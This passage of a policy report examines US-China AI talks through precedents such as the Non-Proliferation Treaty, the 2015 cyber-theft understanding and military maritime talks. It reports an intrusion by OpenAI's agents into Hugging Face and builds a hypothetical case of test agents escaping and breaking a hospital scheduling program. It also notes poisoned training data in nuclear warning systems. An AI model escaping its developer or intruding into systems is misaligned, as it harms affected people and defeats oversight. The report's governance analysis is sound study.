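The non-nuclear states won some concessions from the two powers, but less than they asked for. Mexico proposed that the nuclear powers negotiate over specific measures, including an end to all nuclear tests and the elimination of stockpiles. Washington and Moscow agreed to a duty to negotiate, but not to the specific measures. Sweden later persuaded them to add that the arms race should end "at an early date", and Italy proposed the limit on the treaty's duration. The non-nuclear states also wanted protection from attack, but had to settle for a resolution in which the Security Council welcomed promises of help from three nuclear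 powers, each of which could veto any action by the Council.

Nearly every state eventually joined the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and they now have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not acknowledge having them. North Korea joined and then announced its withdrawal in 2003. So the treaty spread much further than most direct deals, and the number of nuclear-armed states stayed well below Kennedy's range. The nuclear powers' side of the bargain went less well, as the superpowers' arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s.

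By taking part in the 1967 negotiations, the non-nuclear states gained a treaty duty to negotiate that they could invoke but had no means of enforcing. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, used it to sue Britain in 2014 for failing to pursue disarmament. The International Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2016 without deciding whether Britain had breached the duty, because it found that the two countries had had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands sued.

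The two powers took two years to get from rival drafts to identical ones, and the wider negotiation took another ten months, which is evidence against the view that two parties always settle faster than many. The wider negotiation may have gone quickly because the two powers had already resolved their own disagreement, as Kahler's account of small cores inside large institutions would suggest.

Sweden and Italy had leverage because Washington and Moscow needed their signatures. Whether other countries would have similar leverage over an AI treaty depends on what it would require of them. A US-China agreement to contain dangerous tests would require nothing of Australia or Kenya, so they would have little to withhold. An agreement on who may train or publish powerful models would need many more signatures, and the additional signatories could ask for safety duties or access to the models in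 return.

Nuclear inspections would be harder to adapt to AI. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium and plutonium because they are physical materials that states produce in large plants, but someone can copy a trained model to another country in minutes. The chips used to train large models are more like uranium, but they are less useful for tracking a model once it exists. The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also had a convenient test for who counted as a nuclear power, which was whether a state had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. No comparable event separates one group of AI developers from the rest.

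### The 2015 understanding on commercial cyber theft

Computer intrusions are a closer precedent for the harms in July 2026, because the victims are often private companies and it's hard to prove who was responsible. American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing trade secrets and passing them to Chinese companies.

In a memo for the US Senate's finance committee, *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*, Morrison (2019) describes how the pressure grew. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for economic espionage. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions for serious cyberattacks. Shortly before President Xi's state visit that September, journalists reported that the administration might use the order against Chinese entities, possibly before Xi arrived. Beijing sent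 a high-level delegation to Washington for four days of talks. The state visit was the sort of deadline that Fearon found effective, because neither side could move it without embarrassment.

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) also lists a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, to meet twice a year, and a hotline for cases that officials could not resolve at a lower level. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes, which both countries do. The only verification was a review of how well each side answered the other's requests for help.

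Washington conceded very little. Obama maintained that the United States did not steal secrets for commercial gain anyway, according to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). He also kept the option of sanctions in case the hacking continued. Xi told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China.

The best public measurement of what followed is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It used data from its products, monitoring service and break-in investigations to count the times these groups remotely entered a victim's network. It found 262 cases from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five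 in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), American security executives and government advisers took the decline as a sign that China was keeping its word.

The dates don't fit that reading very well, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, perhaps meant to avoid bad publicity. It attributed the longer decline to several causes that overlapped in time: Xi was centralising the army's cyber units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends, security companies were publicly exposing Chinese hackers, and the US government was bringing indictments.

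An analysis in Lawfare argues that American exposure of the hackers helped Xi's own campaign to control them, which made the episode more cooperation than coercion. If so, the threat of sanctions may have led to China's promise but caused little of the fall in hacking.

Part of the fall in FireEye's count may not reflect a real drop in hacking, either. The company mostly saw what happened to its own customers, and its count would also have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused.

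It also found 13 groups that broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the understanding. Investigators cannot easily tell whether these groups breached the understanding, because it covered only theft with a commercial purpose, and the purpose of a theft is not visible from inside the victim's network. One group, for example, collected files from an American technology company on navigational software, which has both military and commercial uses.

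Countries outside the deal seem to have benefited too, since the decline in attacks included organisations in 25 other countries. But one group that had stopped attacking American organisations broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. Such shifts to new targets do not seem to have outweighed the overall fall.

The promise spread quickly. Britain obtained its own from China in 2015, and that November the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, affirmed that "no country should conduct or support" such theft. The G20 wording has the form that Ruggie required of multilateralism, a general principle that applies to every state. It also drops the word "knowingly" from the original promise. But the dialogue and the threat of sanctions remained American, so the other G20 members got the rule without the means of enforcing it.

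The 2015 commitment had weakened by 2018. In August of that year, a US intelligence official still said the volume of Chinese cyber activity was "significantly lower" than before September 2015, though Morrison cautions that the government had published no statistics. In December, the Justice Department charged two hackers, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with breaking into companies that store other firms' data, which gave them access to clients in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that the alleged activity violated the commitment. SecurityWeek reported that Britain's foreign secretary accused China of breaking its promises to both Britain and the G20. According to the indictment, the campaign began in about 2014, so these hackers may not have stopped when the commitment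 was made.

By then the United States had also imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over cyber theft. A penalty already in force gives a country less reason to comply than one it can still avoid.

The 2015 deal is an encouraging precedent for AI because a two-party promise made under pressure became a general rule in two months. But the G20 could adopt it easily because most members had no large programme of commercial theft to give up, whereas a rule on containing dangerous tests would require developers to spend time and money. The 2015 wording also would not have covered the July intrusion, because no government had ordered or knowingly supported it and OpenAI had not intended it. An AI rule would have to cover carelessness as well as intent, by requiring governments to make developers take specific precautions.

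### The maritime talks and the withheld channel

The cyber dialogue met once in 2015, twice in 2016 and again in October 2017. Morrison thinks the trade dispute may then have led to its suspension. The history of the US-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement shows more clearly how a dispute over another issue can close a safety channel.

The American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998, after several tense encounters between their forces. In 1994 an American carrier group had tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea, and in 1996 the United States sent two carrier groups towards Taiwan after China fired missiles into nearby waters. The agreement committed the ministries to regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air, but it didn't include an emergency line. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane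 collided near Hainan in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to them.

The United States and China later added rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, which their officers review at the meetings. They based part of these rules, agreed in November 2014, on a code for unplanned encounters at sea that 21 Pacific navies had adopted that April. The cyber promise spread in the opposite direction, from a two-party deal to a wider group.

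In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Beijing responded by cutting off the maritime meetings and its other military channels with Washington, as Defense News' *US restarts third set of military-to-military talks with China* (2024) recounts. It suspended climate talks at the same time. No ship or aircraft had broken the maritime rules. Beijing withheld the military talks as a sanction against the United States because American officials plainly wanted them. Those officials warned for more than a year that the lack of contact made an accidental conflict more likely. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

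Such a sanction also endangers the side that imposes it, since Chinese sailors and pilots face the same risk of collision. Beijing may have judged that it had less to lose, because it would prefer American forces to stay away from its coast, and talks that make close encounters safer also make it easier for those forces to keep coming. This made China the stronger party on the issue by the definition Fearon uses, whatever the relative size of the two navies.

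Beijing could then offer to resume the talks. Xi agreed to restart military talks when he met President Biden on 15 November 2023 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024), and the maritime group met in Honolulu the following April. It had last met in December 2021 (Clark, *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*). The two sides have met twice a year since the talks resumed, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In November 2026 they met in Shanghai during the week of President Trump's summit with Xi in Shenzhen. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, presented the meeting as carrying out what the two leaders had agreed. The talks therefore still follow relations between the leaders, which were good that week.

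A dispute over Taiwan or chips could close an AI incident channel in the same way. The Cold War hotline was sturdier. It stayed open during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, when the superpowers backed opposite sides, presumably because losing contact was equally dangerous for both. With AI, the stakes may be less even. If the agents most likely to escape are American, China needs the warnings more, and Washington could punish Beijing by withholding them. If the channel closed, third countries would also lose their chance of hearing warnings second-hand.

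## The US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

US and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then did not formally discuss AI risks for two years. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue and open an incident channel, but put off deciding almost everything about how the channel would work.

### Geneva, May 2024

The two delegations came to Geneva to discuss different things. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks. The Chinese side sent foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. China tried to link AI safety to export controls, and the United States refused. In such a trade, Washington would have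 given up part of its technological lead in return for promises it had no good way to check.

Analysts disagree about how expert the American team was. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes a team of technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the channel's collapse to its reliance on generalist diplomats and White House staff. Both could be right if the officials knew the technology but lacked the support of an agency with both the ability to test the leading models and authority over their developers.

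The one concrete understanding of that period came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel depended on a few officials, and it ended when they left after the change of administration in Washington, along with Center's post at the State Department. Neither side withheld the talks as a sanction, the way Beijing withheld military talks in 2022.

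### From the Beijing summit to a first session

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and would not be released to the public. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their systems. The group, which has since grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart talks. Singer expected Chinese models to reach similar capabilities soon, so each government had reason to worry about what people might do with the other country's models.

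President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. During the visit, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television interviewer that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep AI models away from non-state actors. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed a few days later that the presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. The ministry described the aim more loosely, as making AI serve "the common well-being of the international community". Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit. Washington had issued no equivalent statement when the Asia Society's paper appeared, so the American account came from Bessent's remarks.

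Bessent thought talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article published after the summit. They started after about four months. In May the presidents had also agreed that Xi would visit Washington in the fall, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The two countries' trade negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before the visit and as it began. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that AI was on their agenda by 21 September.

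China's Commerce Ministry later described these exchanges as the first session of the AI dialogue. The ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, would set up the dialogue, according to its statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides were discussing a formal way to communicate about risks such as uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026).

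The two governments also settled their 2015 understanding on cyber theft just before a state visit by Xi. Bessent's estimate in May had little effect as a deadline, but the state visit, which neither side could easily move, led them to produce a text within days. A single repetition is consistent with Fearon's claim about deadlines but doesn't prove it.

### What the two governments agreed

The White House published its account on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the relevant part of each, and the two passages match almost word for word.

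| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | An agreement to establish one for SI incidents | An agreement to establish one for AI incidents |

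The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House listed the new term among the things the presidents had agreed on, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry was more careful, saying that China "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Chinese officials continued to write "AI".

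This is probably only a difference in terminology, but many researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. If an American official read the agreement in that sense, no incident so far would qualify for the channel. A working document would have to specify which systems it covers.

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that neither government specified when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information a warning should contain. Arab48 adds that the White House did not say which government offices would run it. Neither side promised to use the channel. The United States and the Soviet Union did not accept a duty to warn each other until eight years after they set up their hotline.

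The rest of the summit package included more figures than the part on AI. The two sides reached a consensus on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. They also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They had settled fewer practical details on AI than the negotiators of the 1963 hotline had on theirs.

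### Whether the channel is operating

Bessent described the channel as unfinished when he spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said the two countries were establishing a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, to advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

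Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for closer communication about safety risks and for human control of the technology. It mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* cites the Chinese account and reports that both sides pledged more cooperation on AI, but Xinhua's English text includes only Xi's appeal. The White House had not yet published its own account.

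There appears to be no public record that the session due by November took place, or that anyone has opened or tested the channel. Officials may have met privately, since confidentiality is one attraction of two-party talks. The governments could also claim that the presidents' conversation was the promised exchange, which is how the Korea Times interpreted the White House's wording in September. The number of sessions is also uncertain. China's Commerce Ministry treats the September talks as the first, whereas Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports the US administration's view that the first talks would come in November.

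The trade side of the package is better documented. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, through which the two governments manage trade in non-sensitive goods, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The presidents could discuss AI again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What made the talks possible

The first concern behind the talks was misuse of AI by non-state actors. Mythos better explains why the talks began than the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened two months after the presidents agreed in May to hold a dialogue. Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have a tool that finds flaws in banks and power grids, and neither has to give up anything by discussing the danger.

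The agent incidents may explain why the governments added an incident channel. Bessent's public remarks in May were about keeping models away from non-state actors, and by September they also covered agents that nobody controls. But in May Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had already proposed a way to communicate about AI incidents, and warned that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. The summer's incidents probably made that idea more urgent.

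The trade negotiations provided a meeting place and negotiators who could speak for their presidents. China's Commerce Ministry counted the consensus on AI among the results of that round of trade talks. This connection between trade and AI is weaker than issue linkage, because there is no sign that either country made a tariff concession in exchange for the AI dialogue. Neither side had conceded anything on AI that would require a concession in return.

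Putting AI in the trade talks carries a risk. The governments extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027. If they have a dispute over tariffs after that, the same two officials will be responsible for handling both the dispute and the AI dialogue.

The two governments came together over the risk of non-state actors using AI, but addressing that risk leads to one of their hardest disputes. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, so non-state actors can already download them. Keeping powerful models away from these users would eventually mean restricting what Chinese companies publish. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to regard any American pressure on this point as an attempt to weaken its companies in the name of safety. Washington would also have trouble asking for such restrictions, since its own AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models.

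### What held them back

Trump had little interest in new limits. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After meeting Xi, he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that he intended to stay ahead. In remarks quoted in Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, he described the talks on the subject as lengthy but also said he and Xi had not spent much time on it.

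His suspicion has some basis. If the two countries agreed not to build models beyond a certain level of capability, the leading country would reach the limit first and have to stop, while the other could keep catching up. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA, a US government broadcaster, that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this makes any agreement harder. The objection is much weaker against an incident channel, because warning another country about an escaped agent does not slow anyone's research.

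US export controls on chips remained the other obstacle. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres outside China. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company concerned has its headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead.

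Bessent, the American official in charge of reducing AI risks with China, was also pressing for the measures most likely to anger it. The Straits Times reports that his department helped to draft the latest curbs, and he had publicly complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting sales of certain Nvidia chips to China. Trump was more cautious. US media reported that he had put off tougher limits, and he told journalists that he didn't want to insult China just before his visit.

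The rule did not stop the Shenzhen meeting. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips, and Xi said that the two sides should prevent disagreements from escalating. This suggests that Beijing did not want to sacrifice the wider relationship over the rule. We can infer less about the AI dialogue, because China had no working channel to suspend. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal to test the truce further.

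Several people who disagree about much else want chips kept out of the AI talks. McGuire favours tighter export controls and thinks cooperation on safety can continue alongside them. Singer rejects any trade of chips for safety. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, told AFP that handling chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. But both governments would have to keep the issues separate under pressure, and Beijing did not do this with the maritime talks in 2022.

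### How the channel should work

MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange between technical experts on a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests models and reduces these risks, then decide for itself what to adopt. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Neither country would make its safety measures conditional on the other's. Chip controls, restrictions on open-weight models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

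This design is attractive because it gives neither country anything to cheat on. A country that learns a better way to test a model gains from using it whatever the other does, so the exchange needs no verification and could continue despite considerable mistrust. But it would do little about expensive precautions that each government would rather leave to the other. The prisoner's dilemma applies to those precautions, and sharing information doesn't change the payoffs. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

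McGuire has set a more ambitious goal. In a passage that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, he argues for agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development in return for modest constraints on American capabilities. They object that this would turn the talks into arms control. After the September summit, however, McGuire said that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. He therefore disagrees with them more about the eventual aim than about the next step.

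Constraints would also raise the question of who sets them. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, supports exchanges on incident reporting and methods for testing models, but she has ruled out China being "folded passively into" rules that the United States defines alone. Sun Chenghao wants red lines that both sides can accept, which would require a common way to describe how serious a risk is.

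China already has a system for grading AI risks that could serve as a common scale. It is part of the second version of an AI safety framework, which a standards committee and the national cyber-emergency centre issued in September 2025. The Asia Society's paper treats the framework as a natural reference for technical talks. A common scale would help an incident channel because an official could report an event at an agreed level without debating its seriousness on the phone. The United States would struggle to reciprocate because Washington cannot easily compare a secret threshold with a Chinese one. Under an executive order of June 2026, US agencies are to use a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities to decide which models need special attention.

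Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. He thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods if the two sides find a way to protect sensitive information.

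The Asia Society's paper questions whether either government has the right institution for the job. In both countries, the bodies that know how to test models are separate from the ones with authority. The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot order them to do anything. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

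China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutes. The association does not test models itself, but several of its members do. China's foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate with Americans but cannot direct the security and industrial agencies that would have to carry out an agreement. According to the paper, a working arrangement is likely to take at least one or two years.

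Putting Bessent and He in charge solved part of this problem, because each has access to his president. It added no technical knowledge, and Bessent has only a small staff for the task. MacCarthy and Schonander had warned in July that sending a senior political figure without experts could repeat the Geneva mismatch. Neither government has published a list of participants in the September session.

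The design that suits the dialogue may not suit the incident channel. Experts can exchange testing methods without embarrassing anyone, but a government that reports an escaped agent admits a failure by one of its companies and may reveal a weakness to a rival. It will be tempted to wait and hope that nobody notices. Triolo's order of steps is more convincing for the channel, because a government is more likely to learn of an incident if companies must report to it, though it could still choose not to pass the warning on.

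### One incident through the channel

A hypothetical case shows how many decisions are still open. Suppose an American developer is testing agents in a closed environment in March 2027. On Monday, some of them escape and get into a scheduling program that hospitals in Chengdu and Jakarta use. On Tuesday, the developer notices the traffic and traces the agents. On Wednesday, the program fails, and the hospital in Chengdu has to close its operating theatres.

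The developer must first decide whether to tell anyone. If it does, it might call the FBI, the agency that protects critical infrastructure, or CAISI, which knows its models. None of these leads the dialogue with China, so someone would have to bring the matter to the Treasury, which does. Washington would then decide whether the event was serious enough to report to Beijing. That depends on what kind of event triggers a report, and experts expect different triggers. Triolo thinks unauthorised access to online resources in either country is a likely choice. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm.

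| Possible trigger | When Washington would have to warn Beijing |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access in either country (Triolo) | Tuesday, once the developer knows where the agents are |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Wednesday, when the operating theatres close |
| An undefined emergency, as in the 1963 hotline memorandum | Never, though it could call as soon as it judged the matter urgent |
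| The texts of September 2026 | Never, because they contain no duty to warn |

The first two rows differ by a day, which could be enough time for the hospital to disconnect the program. An early trigger would also produce more calls about events that turn out to be harmless, and officials who receive many such calls may stop taking them seriously.

He Lifeng's trade officials could then take the call in Beijing, but they do not run hospital networks. They would have to pass the warning to the cyberspace regulator, the police or the national cyber-emergency centre, whose responsibilities overlap. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks a warning should quickly reach both countries' leaders if the incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The two governments have not said whether a hospital would count, or who would decide at night.

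It is harder to agree on what the warning should contain. Engineers in Chengdu would want to know which flaw the agents had used, which passwords they held and which addresses they were working from. If the warning left out the flaw, Beijing would know it had a problem but not how to fix it. American intelligence officials might still prefer to keep the flaw secret, since the National Security Agency breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. According to the Asia Society's paper, the agency will probably demand a major role in assessing models.

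If the hospital's engineers instead found the intruder first, on Monday night, Beijing would want to ask whether the agents were American. The US government couldn't answer until the developer noticed them on Tuesday. The 2015 understanding on cyber theft at least provided for reviews of how well each side responded to requests for help. The 2026 texts contain no such provision, and neither government has said how long it would wait for an explanation before trying to shut down the servers the agents were using.

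The hospital in Jakarta uses the same program, but Indonesia is not part of the channel. Washington could easily warn Indonesia separately, but neither government has promised to pass on what it learns through the channel. Cai argued in May that AI governance should not become a closed club of a few technological powers, and Beijing says it wants the United Nations to have the central role.

If the attacker were a criminal group running a Chinese open-weight model on rented servers, no developer would be in a position to notice an escape, and Beijing might know no more about the attack than Washington did. Misuse of this kind was Bessent's original reason for the talks, but the channel would be unlikely to give either government an early warning. Either could still use it to ask the other for help.

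## Human control of weapons in two-party talks and at the United Nations

The incident channel would deal with AI that escapes its developer or that criminals misuse. Armed forces also use AI on purpose, and their mistakes could kill people in countries that had no say in its use. According to Washington, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons, and with Trump that they should stay in control of military action in general. The United Nations worked on both subjects at about the same time, so we can compare its results with those of the two-party talks.

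### One sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". On other military uses of AI, they said only that the two countries should weigh the risks and act prudently. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made the statement on nuclear weapons before. Dawn reported that China's official summary also affirmed the need for human control. The commitment therefore rests on each government's summary of the meeting, not on a signed document.

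Washington gave up nothing in Lima, because the Biden administration had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Washington gained Xi's agreement, though to a narrower promise.

The Lima sentence is narrower because it covers only the decision. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, also includes the sensors that detect an attack, the tools that plan a response and the links that carry orders. For example, an AI system that monitors early-warning satellites could misidentify a space launch as a missile attack and report that the president has ten minutes to respond. If the president ordered a strike because of that false report, a human would still have made the decision, as the Lima sentence requires.

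*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, gives several reasons to take this danger seriously. Engineers have little real data on nuclear crises to train or test such a system, so it may do well in simulations but fail in use. An adversary might corrupt the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat. Officers under pressure may also trust a machine's recommendation too readily because it seems more objective than a colleague's judgement.

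### The General Assembly's wider text

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which covers the whole nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3). The resolution demands human control and oversight of NC3, including any parts that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell other states voluntarily how they carry out those policies, as far as national security allows.

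In the false-alarm example, a government following this text would have to do more than the Lima sentence calls for. Someone would need to be able to oversee the warning system as well as make the final decision. But the resolution doesn't define control or oversight, so a government could claim to comply by assigning an officer to watch a screen. The word "demands" also overstates the Assembly's powers, because the resolution is not legally binding.

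The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour of the resolution and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The table lists how each of them voted, the reasons RSIS reports, and any statements of their own about human control that the resolution notes or that they have made since.

| State | Vote | Reason | Statement on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
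| United States | Against | Text ignores the benefits of AI for NC3 | Lima, 2024 |
| France and the United Kingdom | Against | Same as the United States | Long-standing national policy |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject first | None noted |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers' reasons | Lima, 2024 |
| India | Abstained | None reported | Speech at the UN, October 2026 |
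| Pakistan | Abstained | Text leaves out risks beyond NC3 and differences between states' practices | None noted |
| Israel and North Korea | Against | None reported | None noted |

The resolution took note of the Lima statement and urged other states to make similar ones. The United States voted against the resolution, although it had made a commitment in that statement, and China abstained.

RSIS infers from the opposition that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations that nuclear powers would rather avoid. That seems reasonable for Britain and France, whose policy was already close to what the text asked of them. The American vote is harder to interpret, because the United States also opposed a second resolution in 2025, on military AI in general, that it had supported in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Trump had replaced Biden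 by then, and his administration objected to the UN having this role at all, whatever the text said about nuclear weapons. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology.

### The spoken understanding in Shenzhen

In November 2026 Trump appeared to go much further than Biden had. The day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him using two different standards. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview he mentioned only major operations, saying that no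 one should launch them "without a human being involved".

The difference would matter in a battle. Suppose a commander approves an attack and releases 200 drones, which then choose their own targets for six hours. The attack meets a standard that requires human involvement in major operations, because a human approved the launch. If humans must be involved in any military decision, someone would have to approve each strike, or at least each type of target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that the administration has not said which standard it means. American officials had reason to know how much such wording matters, because the Pentagon had already had a dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

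There appears to be no joint text that could settle the question. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement was missing from every written statement released after the talks. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump told journalists that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but the White House did not answer a request for details.

The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which says Xi proposed to Trump that the two countries ensure "that AI remains under human control". The sentence doesn't mention weapons, and according to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's summary also leaves out any limits on military systems.

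Beijing has not contradicted Bessent either. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described and preferred to keep it private, or Bessent may have described a general remark about human control as a commitment about weapons. Without a Chinese statement, we can't tell which. After Lima, by contrast, both governments published summaries containing the same promise.

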